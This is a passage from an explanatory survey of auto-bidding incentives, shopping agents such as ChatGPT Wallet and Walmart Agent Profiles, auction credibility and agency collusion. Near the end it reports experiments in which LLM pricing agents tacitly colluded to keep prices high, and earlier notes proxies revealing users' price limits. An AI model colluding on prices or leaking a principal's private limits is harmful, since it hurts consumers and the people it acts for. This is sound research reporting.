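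Alimohammadi and colleagues also found conditions under which neither of two advertisers gains by lying. The queries are ordered by the ratio of the florist's value to the garden centre's, from lowest to highest. Neither advertiser gains by lying if, in this order, the ratio rises more and more slowly and the garden centre's values never fall. The two advertisers then want the same queries most, so they compete hard for every query. The example fails the second condition because the garden centre's values fall from 100 to 1. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and Alimohammadi and colleagues expect first-price auctions to be incentive compatible in many natural settings.

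### Cautious and optimistic advertisers

Liaw and Zhu (2025), in *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding*, object that this definition is too strict, because it requires the worst result of honest reporting to be at least as good as the best result of any lie. Suppose an auction ignores the reports but has two equilibria, worth 10 and 20 to an advertiser. Lying can't help, yet the auction fails to meet the definition, because an honest report might bring 10 and a lie 20.

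Liaw and Zhu propose two milder tests of whether an advertiser gains by misreporting its target. A cautious advertiser compares the worst equilibrium after an honest report with the worst after a false one, while an optimistic advertiser compares the best ones. Both tests cover only understated targets, since overstating a target could cause the advertiser to exceed its true limit. For advertisers with target costs, second-price auctions pass both tests if auto-bidders can choose each bid freely. With uniform bidding, they prove this only for two advertisers.

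Liaw and Zhu disagree with Alimohammadi and colleagues partly because they make different assumptions about bids. Alimohammadi and colleagues' target-cost example seems to fail the cautious test. The targets are 0.4 and 0.7 per unit of value, but their argument requires every auto-bidder to bid at least 1 per unit, while Liaw and Zhu require only that it bid at least its target. Under this weaker assumption, the understated target has an additional equilibrium in which the advertiser wins nothing, so a cautious advertiser no longer prefers it.

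With budgets, the florist would fail the cautious test, because its worst result is 42.1 or less if it is honest and 72.1 if it lies. This failure depends on the rule that nobody bids above value. Liaw and Zhu note that without any rule about bids, one advertiser can bid without limit while the others bid zero, so the best case is always to win everything and the worst is to win nothing, whatever the budgets.

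The proof for freely chosen bids also has the winner of each query bid infinitely high to keep rivals away. Real auto-bidders are unlikely to settle on such bids. An advertiser that can predict which equilibrium its market will reach may still gain by lying, even if the best and worst cases favour honesty.

### Following the market after a change of target

Li and Tang follow one market from its old equilibrium to a new one instead of comparing every possible equilibrium. One advertiser in a second-price market states a tighter target cost than before, and all the auto-bidders then adjust step by step:

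1. The advertiser's auto-bidder has to lower its bids. A rival that shares a query with it can't afford the whole query, so it lowers its bids too, and another rival follows.
2. A fourth auto-bidder had been paying prices set by these three. It now pays less and can afford to raise its bids.
3. Its higher bids raise the rivals' costs elsewhere, and they give up some of their most expensive queries.
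4. The advertiser with the tighter target ends up with a larger share of the query it had been sharing.

So it gains value by claiming to be stricter than it is. This is consistent with Liaw and Zhu's result for uniform bidding, which covers two advertisers and compares only best and worst cases.

In another of Li and Tang's examples, one advertiser values two queries at 2 and 1, and the other values them at 1 and 2. Each may pay up to the value it receives. In one equilibrium each advertiser wins the query it values more, but in two others one advertiser wins both queries and the other gets nothing. In Li and Tang's computer-generated markets, an advertiser fairly often won nothing in one equilibrium and a good deal in another. They also prove that finding even an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-hard, so real auto-bidders may never reach the equilibrium that all these definitions assume.

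In this first-price market, the platform adjusts each advertiser's value for its target, gives each query to the advertiser with the highest adjusted value, and charges that adjusted value. Each advertiser then does best by reporting its true target, whatever the others report, and the outcome is unique.

*Tight Inapproximability for Welfare-Maximizing Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) starts from the 2019 result that every second-price equilibrium achieves at least half of the best possible welfare, measured by what advertisers would be willing to pay for what they win. It proves limits on how closely anyone can approximate the best equilibrium, even when advertisers have only return targets. The one-half guarantee applies to the targets advertisers state, so if they misstate them, it may not hold for their true targets. *Mechanism Design via Market Clearing-Prices for Value Maximizers* (2026)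 designs a mechanism for advertisers whose budgets and return targets are both private.

### Evidence from real markets

Nearly all of these results are theorems or simulations, and the field evidence mostly concerns their assumptions. Li and Tang cite a 2021 study by Negin Golrezaei, Ilan Lobel and Renato Paes Leme, which found in data from Google's advertising exchange, AdX, that advertisers behave as if they had return targets. This supports the model's assumption about what advertisers want, but it doesn't show whether they report their targets honestly.

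The closest evidence on whether advertisers report honestly concerns first-price auctions with uniform bidding. *Revenue Guarantees in Autobidding Platforms* (2026) cites a 2019 evaluation using real-world data, which found that advertisers had very little incentive to misreport their values and budgets. This fits the theory, but the evaluation measured how much advertisers could gain by lying, not how often they lie.

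In November 2021, Google moved its AdSense auctions for content, video and games from second-price to first-price rules, but kept second-price rules for search and shopping. Li and Tang only guess at Google's reasons, so the change is weak evidence that misreporting was a problem.

Misreporting is hard to observe because the platform sees only the stated limit. If a shop lowers its target from $20 to $15, it may be manipulating the auction, or its profit margin may have shrunk. Experiments are difficult too. If a platform changes the targets of a random half of its advertisers, the change also affects the other half, because both bid for the same queries. Li and Tang found that this interference biased the results of their simulated experiments. In second-price markets, the results were biased even when the platform divided users instead of advertisers.

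### Why learning proxies rank the auctions differently

With Kolumbus and Nisan's learning proxies, users could more safely be honest in first-price auctions than in second-price ones. The results for auto-bidders appear inconsistent with this because the studies make different assumptions.

| Work | Principal's aim | What it reports | Where honesty is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kolumbus and Nisan | profit | value of one item | first-price, if two proxies' bids settle down |
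| Alimohammadi and colleagues | value within a limit | budget or target cost | first-price with uniform bidding |
| Li and Tang | value within a limit | target return | first-price, with bids set by value and target |
| Liaw and Zhu | value within a limit | target cost | second-price, judged by the worst or the best case |

The equilibrium notions also differ. Kolumbus and Nisan's proxies start from scratch and reach one outcome, while the auto-bidding papers mostly consider every stable set of bids, regardless of how the market might reach it.

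Like those learning proxies, auto-bidders can turn a first-price auction into a second-price one. Alimohammadi and colleagues prove that with infinitely many tiny queries and freely chosen bids, the winners and payments are the same in both formats. A principal that wants profit from a single item can then safely report the truth, but an advertiser that spreads one limit over many queries again has the florist's reason to lie. Uniform bidding in a first-price auction removes that reason because the winner's payment no longer depends on the runner-up's bid.

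When the florist reports honestly, no multiplier would win it more within its budget than the one its auto-bidder chooses, given the garden centre's current bids. The florist gains by lying because a false report changes those bids, just as a false report to a learning proxy changes what the rival's proxy learns. To find this kind of within-range regret, a tester would have to change the florist's report and let the garden centre's auto-bidder respond.

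## Shopping agents in use

Since 2025, companies have released proxies for ordinary shoppers, which they call agents. Most of these agents find a product, fill in the checkout and pay the shop's asking price, usually after the shopper has approved the purchase. Unlike the auto-bidders that buy advertising, they mostly don't bid.

### From Instant Checkout to ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), the feature let American ChatGPT users buy from US sellers on the craft marketplace Etsy, one item at a time, without leaving the conversation. The user tapped "Buy" and confirmed the order, address and payment, and the merchant charged the card and shipped the goods. OpenAI promised that over a million merchants on Shopify, which runs online shops for other companies, would follow.

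Less than six months later, OpenAI announced in *Powering product discovery in ChatGPT* that merchants could use their own checkouts, because the first version of Instant Checkout hadn't been flexible enough. People involved in the programme told Modern Retail (2026) that it hadn't driven sales. According to Modern Retail's *2026 will prove whether AI checkout is here to stay* (2026), shoppers who paid inside a chatbot also couldn't immediately link their loyalty programmes, and merchants often didn't know who those shoppers were.

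OpenAI tried again on 13 November 2026 with a service that lets proxies pay with the user's existing card, described in its *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). The service was initially available only to US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro and only through "dots", OpenAI's personal agents. According to The Paypers' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet for agent payments*, the user reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase, then approves it with a security check such as a fingerprint. The card network then issues a substitute card number with its own security code and expiry date, so neither the proxy nor the merchant sees the real card number.

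OpenAI expects that users will eventually approve purchases in advance, within limits on spending, category or time. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Wallet With Visa, Mastercard, Amex* notes that the first version of the wallet doesn't allow this.

### Google, Shopify and Walmart

In January 2026, Google and Shopify presented the Universal Commerce Protocol, an open standard for how proxies and merchants exchange product and order details. On 4 November, Google began using it to let shoppers in Canada buy products inside its AI search and its Gemini chatbot. According to the Polish trade site MediaNews, shoppers pay with card details saved with Google, and the merchant remains the seller.

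Google's Agent Payments Protocol deals with permission to pay. EMARKETER's *Walmart’s OnePay integrates with Google’s agentic protocol* reports that the payment company OnePay will use the protocol to help Google's proxies define users' spending limits, conditions on merchants and controls on reuse.

Shopify has also opened its checkouts to proxies that work inside the shopper's browser. These proxies previously had to read screenshots or parse web pages made for people. According to The Paypers, one new tool reads the checkout, another changes details such as the address, and a third places the order once the buyer has authorised it.

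Walmart goes furthest in letting a proxy buy on its own. It announced Agent Profiles on 21 October 2026 and promised them within a month. Each proxy gets a separate profile in the customer's account. By default the customer approves every purchase, but she can instead let the proxy spend up to a limit. Walmart's examples, reported by MediaNews, are $50, $100 and $200. Walmart may still ask for approval of a purchase within the limit, and its rules forbid proxies to see card details or change the payment method.

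### How authority passes from shopper to merchant

OpenAI built Instant Checkout on the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard it developed with the payment company Stripe. The protocol involves the buyer, the proxy, the merchant and a payment provider, which handles card payments for the merchant. The steps below show how a shopper would buy headphones for $80. They combine OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegated Payment Spec* and an account in Search Engine Journal.

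1. The shopper chooses the headphones. ChatGPT sends the product code to the merchant, which returns a cart with the price and the delivery and payment options.
2. She picks a delivery option. ChatGPT sends the change, and the merchant returns a new total of $85.
3. She selects a card and clicks "Buy".
4. OpenAI sends the payment details to the merchant's payment provider, together with an allowance that covers a single payment of a specific amount to that merchant.
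5. The payment provider returns a token, a code that stands for this allowance.
6. OpenAI passes the token to the merchant. If the merchant accepts the order, it uses the token to charge $85 through its payment provider, and then ships the headphones.

The token can't be used for a second purchase or at another shop. It also reveals little about the shopper's reservation price. If the headphones are worth $120 to her, the merchant learns only that she agreed to pay $85. A spending limit set in advance gives the proxy more freedom. With a limit of $100, it could spend $95 on headphones that don't work with her phone and still be within its authority.

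The protocol also determines which messages a proxy can send to a merchant. The proxy can open an order, change the quantity, delivery method or customer details, and complete or cancel the order. None of these messages lets it propose a price, such as $70 for the headphones.

### Buying at a posted price

In a posted-price mechanism, a shop sets a price and each buyer takes it or leaves it. The value a buyer reports to her proxy can change whether it buys, but not the price it pays. If headphones are worth $80 to her and cost $90, claiming that they are worth $100 makes the proxy buy them at a $10 loss to her. The mechanism is strategyproof, and also obviously strategyproof in Li's sense, because the buyer can see the result of each choice without considering what anyone else does.

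She also has no reason to mislead a loyal proxy when she can choose among several products, provided that the prices don't depend on what she or her proxy reveals. But the proxy still has to know her tastes well enough to pick the right one.

| Headphones | Worth to her | Price | Her gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $90 | $60 | $30 |
| Sport | $120 | $80 | $40 |
| Studio | $150 | $140 | $10 |

A proxy with a perfect model of her preferences would buy the Sport pair. Suppose it overestimates how much she cares about sound quality and proposes the Studio pair. She sees headphones worth $150 to her at a price of $140, and approves. This leaves her $30 worse off than buying the Sport pair would have, but she can't tell that from the approval screen. Requiring her approval lets her block purchases she doesn't want, but it doesn't help her find a better option that the proxy overlooked.

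Merchants are already trying to influence that choice. Digiday's *Welcome to the agentic commerce quarter* (2026) reports a Gartner survey in which 61 percent of senior marketing leaders had adapted their content to make it easier for machines to interpret. Jamie Norwood, a co-founder of the sexual health company Winx Health, told Modern Retail that she had added citations and an awards section to the company's Wikipedia page because chatbots read it. In Bansal and colleagues' simulated market, fake awards were one of the tricks businesses tried on customers' proxies. Winx Health's awards may all be real, but a proxy that counts awards without checking them can't distinguish real ones from fake ones.

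Some proxies in use don't buy at posted prices. eBay's automatic bidding and the auto-bidders in advertising still send bids, and the proxies in Anthropic's Project Deal haggled. Prices are often negotiable in procurement and on resale sites that accept offers, so a proxy there would face the bargaining problems seen in the earlier experiments. But the new consumer products from OpenAI, Google, Shopify and Walmart, as their makers describe them, fit the posted-price description well. Human approval fits a little less well, since Walmart's profiles allow exceptions to it and OpenAI plans some.

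### What the seller can infer

A posted price is strategyproof only if the seller doesn't adjust it to the buyer. Under the Agentic Commerce Protocol, the merchant returns the price after receiving the request, so the order of the steps allows it to quote different prices to different people. If shops did that, a shopper who told her proxy that she didn't care about price might pay more, which would give her a reason to understate her budget.

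OpenAI said that Instant Checkout didn't affect the prices users paid, and Walmart says that proxies see the same prices as people. In the Gartner survey, 39 percent of marketing leaders had tailored "product information, pricing or offers" for decisions by machines. The figure combines pricing with product information and offers, so it doesn't show how many set different prices for proxies.

How much a merchant learns about a shopper depends on how the proxy reaches the shop. Merchants learned less from purchases inside a chatbot than from their own websites. Rachel Levy, chief operating officer of the bedding company Brooklinen, complained to Modern Retail that the company didn't know why customers who came from ChatGPT had started their search there. When shoppers paid through the AI search company Perplexity, the charge appeared to come from a Perplexity employee. A proxy that logs in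 to the shopper's own account reveals much more, because the shop can connect every page the proxy opens with the shopper's past orders.

A checkout form also gives a seller far less information than a conversation does. In Alavi and Nozari's simulated headphone shop, the proxies revealed information about shoppers through their chat with the seller. A checkout form gives the seller a product code and a delivery address, though the address can still indicate whether the shopper lives in an expensive neighbourhood.

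Walmart's spending limits raise a milder form of the problem that stamp collectors had with mail bids, because Walmart both sells the goods and knows the customer's limit. The problem is milder because a customer who sets a limit of $200 may not value any particular toaster at $200, so the limit is a poor guide to her reservation price. But if she suspected that Walmart used the limit to decide which prices or products to show her proxy, it would make sense for her to set a lower one, such as $50.

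### Disputes over access

A proxy can choose only among shops that let it in. Amazon has tried to keep out two of the best-known shopping proxies.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025, accusing it of secretly accessing customers' accounts through its Comet browser, whose built-in agent can log in and place orders. In March 2026, a federal judge temporarily barred Perplexity from using the agent on Amazon. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports that the Ninth Circuit overturned the ban on 4 August, in the first federal appeals court ruling on whether proxies may use online platforms for their users.

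The case depended on a law against computer hacking. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, the court reasoned that Comet needs the user's direction to shop on Amazon, so the user, rather than Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. The court thus treated the proxy's visit as the principal's own. It also held that a ban "would impair consumer choice", as quoted in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026). According to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026), the court left this ruling in place on 10 September. The ruling concerned only the temporary ban, and Amazon can still pursue the lawsuit in the lower court.

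Ten days later, Amazon blocked Muse, a personal agent that Meta had launched on 8 September. Muse browses websites, fills in forms and pays with a single-use card number from Stripe. Its users saw a message that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating Amazon's conditions of use. Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon had first asked Meta to remove the site from Muse. Amazon's terms require proxies to identify themselves in the requests they send, and SC Media's *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its marketplace* reports that Muse didn't. Amazon also objected that Muse could see customers' account pages and order histories. In its launch announcement, quoted in Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*, Meta had said that Muse can use passwords and payment methods without seeing them,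 but that assurance doesn't cover order histories.

In late September, Amazon was in talks with Meta and wouldn't comment on legal action, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. The Perplexity ruling doesn't settle this dispute, because Amazon could still rely on its terms of service as a contract. Adidas has reportedly moved to keep proxies from buying on its site, while Shopify has partnered with Muse and Walmart sells through Muse.

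Amazon has a commercial reason to care which proxy its customers use, because a proxy may never show its user Amazon's adverts. Amazon earned $20 billion from advertising in the third quarter of 2026, according to figures from Enders Analysis in Digiday. It also has its own shopping agents, including Buy for Me, which purchases from other companies' sites. Amazon says it identifies itself and lets brands opt out.

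When a store blocks shopping agents, the shopper's proxy has fewer offers to choose from. If Amazon sells the Sport headphones for $70 and every other shop charges $80, a shopper whose loyal proxy can't use Amazon pays $10 more. She has no reason to lie to the proxy, since nothing she reports would get it past the block. She may do better to shop on Amazon herself.

### How many people use them

Purchases that a proxy completes from start to finish are still rare. The research firm EMARKETER forecasts that they will account for $1.44 billion of US online retail sales in 2026, $1.59 billion in 2027 and $1.76 billion in 2028. Digiday, which reports the forecast, gives "$2.17 trillion" for 2030. This is almost certainly a misprint for $2.17 billion, the result of 11 percent annual growth from the 2028 figure. For comparison, the consultancy Bain expects US retail sales to pass $1 trillion in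 November and December 2026 alone.

Many more people use AI to look for products but make the purchase themselves. In Bain's survey of more than 1,100 consumers, published in September 2026, 24 percent of US online shoppers planned to start their holiday shopping on an AI platform, up from 17 percent a year earlier. Muse had more than 10 million users, according to a TechCrunch figure repeated by MediaNews, and shopping was among their main activities. Forrester's *What It Means That The Leader In “Agentic Commerce” Just Pulled Back* reports a March 2026 survey of adults in the United States, Britain and Canada who regularly ask chatbots and similar services for answers. Fewer respondents had used these services to complete a purchase than for any other purpose.

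Adobe found that in September 2026, visitors who reached US shopping sites from AI tools were 90 percent more likely to buy than other visitors. In August 2025, they had been 9 percent less likely. The increase doesn't show that the tools give good advice, because someone who has already compared headphones in a chatbot is probably closer to buying when she clicks a link than someone who is just browsing.

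Most people want to approve purchases themselves. In 2026 the identity-management company Okta asked consumers how likely they were to let a proxy complete a purchase they hadn't reviewed. According to Digiday, 31 percent said very or rather likely and 67 percent said unlikely, including 41 percent who wouldn't do it at all. Among early adopters, 62 percent were willing. An earlier survey by the marketing company Omnisend found that 34 percent of people were willing to let an assistant buy for them. Okta sells tools for controlling access, so it benefits from such worries. But its results are consistent with the chip-trading experiment, in which far more people wanted an adviser than a delegate, and with the products, nearly all of which require approval before buying.

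### The richer markets that economists expect

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coasean Singularity?* that proxies will do much more than fill in checkouts, making practical market designs that have so far worked mainly in theory. Their main example is deferred acceptance, which a job market could use to match applicants with employers. Applicants would have to rank hundreds of jobs, which few people would do, so hiring and dating sites recommend options instead, often the same popular ones to everybody. If a proxy could turn a paragraph about someone's wishes into a full ranking, the site could use deferred acceptance, which is the better mechanism.

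The experiments lend this some support. In simulation, Soumalias and colleagues' proxies turned a paragraph into usable preferences over timetables, and the models that Hoshino and colleagues tested nearly always submitted honest rankings to deferred acceptance. But as of late 2026, the big product launches have been in retail, where posted prices leave little to negotiate. Shahidi and colleagues had expected proxies to catch on first in areas such as property and job search, where people already hire human agents or rely on matching platforms.

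Shahidi and colleagues say proxies would make it easier to find out what people want, enforce commitments and verify identity. The payment protocols make progress on the last two. A token limits the proxy to one amount at one shop, and OpenAI advises merchants to recognise its proxies by signed requests. A market with deferred acceptance would need enforcement and verification too, along with people's detailed preferences, which a posted-price shop doesn't have to collect.

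It would also need an operator willing to change its rules. A shopper can bring her own proxy to any shop that doesn't block it, but an applicant can't introduce deferred acceptance by herself. The hiring site has to adopt it, and enough employers and applicants have to submit rankings for the same round. Shahidi and colleagues themselves warn that platforms might admit only the proxies they prefer. (One of the five, Andrey Fradkin, worked for Amazon when they wrote the paper.)

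Approval is harder in these markets too. A shopper can check a total of $85 in seconds, but an applicant who had to check a ranking of 300 jobs would be doing most of the work the proxy was meant to save her. Approval would also slow down haggling. Shahidi and colleagues point out that a proxy doesn't get tired or impatient, so it could start negotiating over a summer rental more than a year ahead and talk to many owners at once. It couldn't do that if it had to wait for a fingerprint before every offer. The tenant would have to tell it her maximum price in advance, and the proxy's provider could then hold that number throughout the negotiations.

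## What the proxy's provider learns and can do with it

To act for someone, a proxy needs at least a rough idea of what she would pay. If the proxy runs on the provider's computers, the provider usually has that information too. The provider may also sell advertising, charge merchants a fee or run the market where the proxy trades.

### Three ways to use a principal's value

Suppose a buyer would pay up to 100 for a used bicycle and the seller would accept 60. If they split the difference, the price is 80 and each gains 20. But a seller who knows the buyer's limit can ask for 99 and wait, which leaves the buyer a gain of 1. In the bargaining experiments, some proxies revealed the limit in conversation. A provider could also pass it to the seller directly, and the transcript would not show it.

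An operator that sees bids of 100 and 70 in a second-price auction can raise the price from 70 to 99 by entering a false bid of 99. Stamp collectors feared this trick, and software could carry it out in every auction.

A provider may also work for two rivals at once. Suppose its clients value an item at 100 and 80, and the highest bid from anyone else is 30. If the provider submits both bids, the client with the higher value wins and pays 80. If it withholds the bid of 80, she pays 30. Her rival would have lost anyway, so only the seller loses. But the provider could instead withhold the bid of 100, perhaps because the other client pays it a higher fee. The client with the higher value then misses the gain of 20 she would have made if the provider had submitted both bids.

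Strategyproofness prevents none of this. If the rival bid is fixed at 99, bidding 100 is still as good as any other bid. But the operator chose 99 after seeing the winner's bid of 100, and would have chosen 79 if she had bid 80. Strategyproofness also covers only participants who act alone, not two whose bids come from the same provider.

### Why second-price auctions were rare

In *Why Are Vickrey Auctions Rare?*, Rothkopf, Teisberg and Kahn (1990) asked why sellers seldom used sealed second-price auctions despite their advantages in theory. They blamed fear of cheating and, above all, bidders' reasons for not revealing their true values.

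Those reasons exist even if the auctioneer is honest. Suppose a builder can do a job for 6 million, bids that amount, and wins the contract at 8 million, the next-lowest bid. If its suppliers and workers learn its bid, they know there is 2 million to bargain over. The builder may therefore prefer to bid more than its cost. *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* (Rothkopf, 2007) later listed both the disclosure of confidential information and the auctioneer's use of false bids among the objections to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which extends the second-price rule to several items.

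Mere suspicion of cheating also changes how people bid. Suppose two bidders have values equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and both believe that with probability q the auctioneer will insert a false bid just below the highest one. They therefore expect the winner to pay her own bid with probability q and the second-highest bid otherwise. If her rival bids a fixed fraction of his value, a bidder with value v who bids b has an average gain proportional to vb − (1 + q)b²/2. This is largest at b = v/(1 + q), so it is an equilibrium for each to bid their own value divided by 1 + q.

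| Suspected chance of cheating | Bid of someone with value 100 | Average revenue if the auctioneer is honest | Average revenue if she cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 10% | 90.9 | 30.3 | 60.6 |
| 25% | 80 | 26.7 | 53.3 |
| 50% | 66.7 | 22.2 | 44.4 |
| 100% | 50 | 16.7 | 33.3 |

A first-price auction would bring in 33.3 on average whatever the bidders suspected, since the winner knows she will pay her own bid. An honest auctioneer under any suspicion therefore earns more from a first-price auction than from a second-price one. Rothkopf and Harstad (1995), in *Two Models of Bid-Taker Cheating in Vickrey Auctions*, reached the same conclusion with a static model, in which an honest auctioneer doesn't choose the second-price format. In their model of repeated auctions, a trusted auctioneer who cheats whenever it is profitable eventually destroys her reputation, though that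 could take a long time if every false bid looks like a real one.

*Credibility in Second-Price Auctions* (2021) tested the effect in a laboratory where participants acted as sellers and kept the revenue. If sellers cheat whenever they can and bidders expect it, a second-price auction should turn into a first-price one. It didn't, and the experimenters attributed this to sellers' reluctance to break the rules. Individuals in a laboratory may be more reluctant to cheat than a company whose software sets millions of prices.

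### Auctions the operator has no reason to rig

*Credible Auctions* (Akbarpour and Li, 2020) models an auctioneer who talks to each bidder privately and can break the rules as long as no single bidder could tell. In a second-price auction, for example, she can charge a winner who bid $100 a price of $99 even if nobody else bid that much, because the winner can't rule out a real $99 bid. An auction is credible if the auctioneer earns at least as much by following the rules as by any such cheating.

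They studied auctions that maximise revenue, in which only the winner pays and the bidders' values are independent and come from the same distribution. No such auction can have all three of these properties:

- Each bidder sends a single sealed bid.
- The auction is strategyproof.
- The auction is credible.

The second-price auction isn't credible, the first-price auction isn't strategyproof, and the ascending auction takes more than one round.

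The ascending auction is credible because of what the auctioneer doesn't know. Suppose values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, an unsold item is worth nothing to her, and the second-last bidder quits at 70. She could pretend that somebody is still bidding and push the price to 80. But the last bidder's value could be anything from 70 to 100, so he will quit a third of the time, and her average revenue falls from 70 to 53. With a sealed bid of 100 in front of her, she can charge 99 without risk. (At low prices, pushing would pay even in the ascending auction, so she needs to set a minimum price openly from the start, in this case 50.)

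A proxy that belongs to the operator removes this protection. eBay's auctions have a rising price, but a user who enters a maximum of 100 has told eBay in advance the price at which she would quit. The construction used to prove the revelation principle also removes it from any mechanism, because its proxies collect everyone's full type. Akbarpour and Li write that such mechanisms "reveal too much".

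This suggests telling a proxy no more than it needs for its next step. The bidder could authorise bids up to 75 and ask the proxy to check with her if the price goes higher. If the real rival stops at 70, a dishonest operator could safely add only about 5 to the price, and nobody learns that she would have paid 100. The drawback is that she has to be available, and she may lose an auction that closes while she's asleep. The advice is also in tension with the earlier finding that a proxy can act better when it knows more. A buyer could tell the proxy what she needs the headphones for, which helps it choose between them, and leave out her salary, which mostly helps someone who wants to charge her more.

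*Shill-Proof Auctions* (2024) studies sellers who pose as bidders. An auction is weakly shill-proof if false bids don't raise the average profit of a seller who knows only how likely different values are, and strongly shill-proof if they don't raise profit even for a seller who knows every bidder's value. Every strongly shill-proof auction is credible, and every credible auction is at least weakly shill-proof. An operator that runs its bidders' proxies knows their values, so the strong standard is the relevant one. A Dutch auction with a suitable minimum price meets it, because the price falls until somebody claims the item, and a false bid can only end the auction without a sale.

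Banchio, Skrzypacz and Yang (2025), in *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions*, show that if the seller's cost is private, even the best first-price auction is no longer credible. For example, a seller with a cost of 60 might promise to refuse any bid below 80. If the highest bid is 70, she would rather accept it, and the bidder can't tell that she broke her promise, because a seller with a lower cost might have accepted 70 anyway. An ascending auction can still produce the best result for her, but a Dutch auction may not be credible.

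The operator can also sell information to a bidder. In a first-price auction with bids of 50 and 35, a high bidder who learned the other bid could cut hers to 36 and share the 14 she saves with the operator. *Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* analyses a version in which the seller offers one bidder a secret deal before any bids arrive. First-price auctions may not withstand such deals, even if the seller announces the rules.

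### One agency bidding for several advertisers

The best evidence on shared intermediaries comes from advertising. Since at least 2011, a growing number of advertisers have handed their bidding to marketing agencies, many of which belong to a few large networks. The same network may therefore bid for several competitors in one auction. *Marketing Agencies and Collusive Bidding in Online Ad Auctions* (Decarolis, Goldmanis and Penta, 2020) derives what happens if the network maximises its clients' total profit.

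Search engines mostly sold their advertising slots by the generalised second-price (GSP) auction, in which higher bidders get better slots and each winner pays, per click, the next bid below its own. Facebook used the VCG auction, in which each advertiser pays the value the others lose because it takes part.

In Decarolis and colleagues' example, five advertisers value a click at 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, and four slots bring 20, 10, 5 and 2 clicks. Without an agency, the competitive equilibrium of either auction yields revenue of 96. The table shows what happens if an agency lowers its clients' bids as far as it can without changing who gets which slot.

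| Agency's clients | GSP revenue | VCG revenue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 | 96 |
| Advertisers valuing a click at 5 and 4 | 79 | 86 |
| Advertisers valuing a click at 5, 4 and 2 | 67 | 77 |

When the agency represents the top two bidders in the GSP auction, it lowers the second-highest bid from 3.15 to just above the third-highest, which is 2.30. This saves the top advertiser 0.85 on each of its 20 clicks and costs the other client nothing.

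The third client brings an indirect gain. The agency cuts that client's bid from 1.60 to just above 1, so the independent advertiser in the third slot pays less for that slot. That advertiser then has less reason to compete for a better slot and lowers its own bid from 2.30 to 2.00, which lets the agency lower the second-highest bid to 2.00 as well. The clients don't have to ask for any of this. In the model, the agency can place only bids that give no client a reason to leave and bid alone.

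The VCG auction loses less revenue here, despite its reputation for being easy to rig, and Decarolis and colleagues prove that this ranking holds in general. Competition among agencies doesn't reliably solve the problem, because stable bids may not exist when several agencies each have several clients in the same auction. Decarolis and colleagues expect cycles like those in the first-price advertising auctions of the early 2000s, which might lead to another form of collusion.

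These results are theoretical, but there is some field evidence. According to *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019), Decarolis and Gabriele Rovigatti found that costs in keyword auctions fell after agencies representing competing bidders merged. That fits the theory, although costs might also have fallen because the merged agencies bid better.

In an antitrust suit, a group of American states led by Texas accused Google of a practice similar to withholding the bid of 80. They alleged that from 2013 a programme called Bernanke withheld the second-highest bid among those from Google's own advertising clients, so that websites received less for their space. Google disputes this. Akbarpour and Li quote a 2017 report in the trade publication Digiday accusing some exchanges, which sell advertising space, of raising their minimum prices after seeing the bids in second-price auctions.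 Advertisers and websites could discover this only by comparing their records.

### Pricing agents that run on the same model

An agency coordinates its clients' bids deliberately, using what they have told it, but language models can arrive at high prices without sharing any private information. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales, and was instructed to maximise long-run profit. Nobody told the agents to cooperate or told them that their rival was a computer, and they could not communicate. Prices still rose quickly to well above the competitive level.

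The wording of the instructions affected both prices and bids. The firms earned almost as much as a monopolist when the prompt repeated the emphasis on long-run profit. A prompt that mentioned sales volume and undercutting led to lower prices, though still above the competitive level. In repeated first-price auctions, agents bid below the equilibrium when the prompt stressed that lower winning bids bring more profit, but not when it stressed that higher bids win more often. Two firms could therefore damage competition with instructions that look harmless, without realising it.

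The agents in the experiment sustained high prices by responding to each other's past prices, in a pattern that resembled reward and punishment. The experiment doesn't show a provider passing secrets between clients. Fish and colleagues kept the agents' conversations out of the model's training data, so one firm's agent couldn't learn the other's plans that way.

If the shared model caused the problem, a mixture of models might solve it. The two main studies of this disagree. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used DeepSeek-R1 agents and found that several differences between firms reduced prices:

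| Competing agents | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one concerned only with immediate profit | 10% |
| One with more data on past prices than the other | 7% |
| One large model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee 2026) tested markets with four firms and models from four companies. When every firm used Claude Haiku 4.5, the firms captured 79 percent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. The figure was 72 percent with a small Gemini model and 24 percent with a small DeepSeek model. With GPT-5 nano it was zero, because prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove customers away. In the short run, a firm could have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 by charging 1.50 while its three rivals held the monopoly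 price of 2.05.

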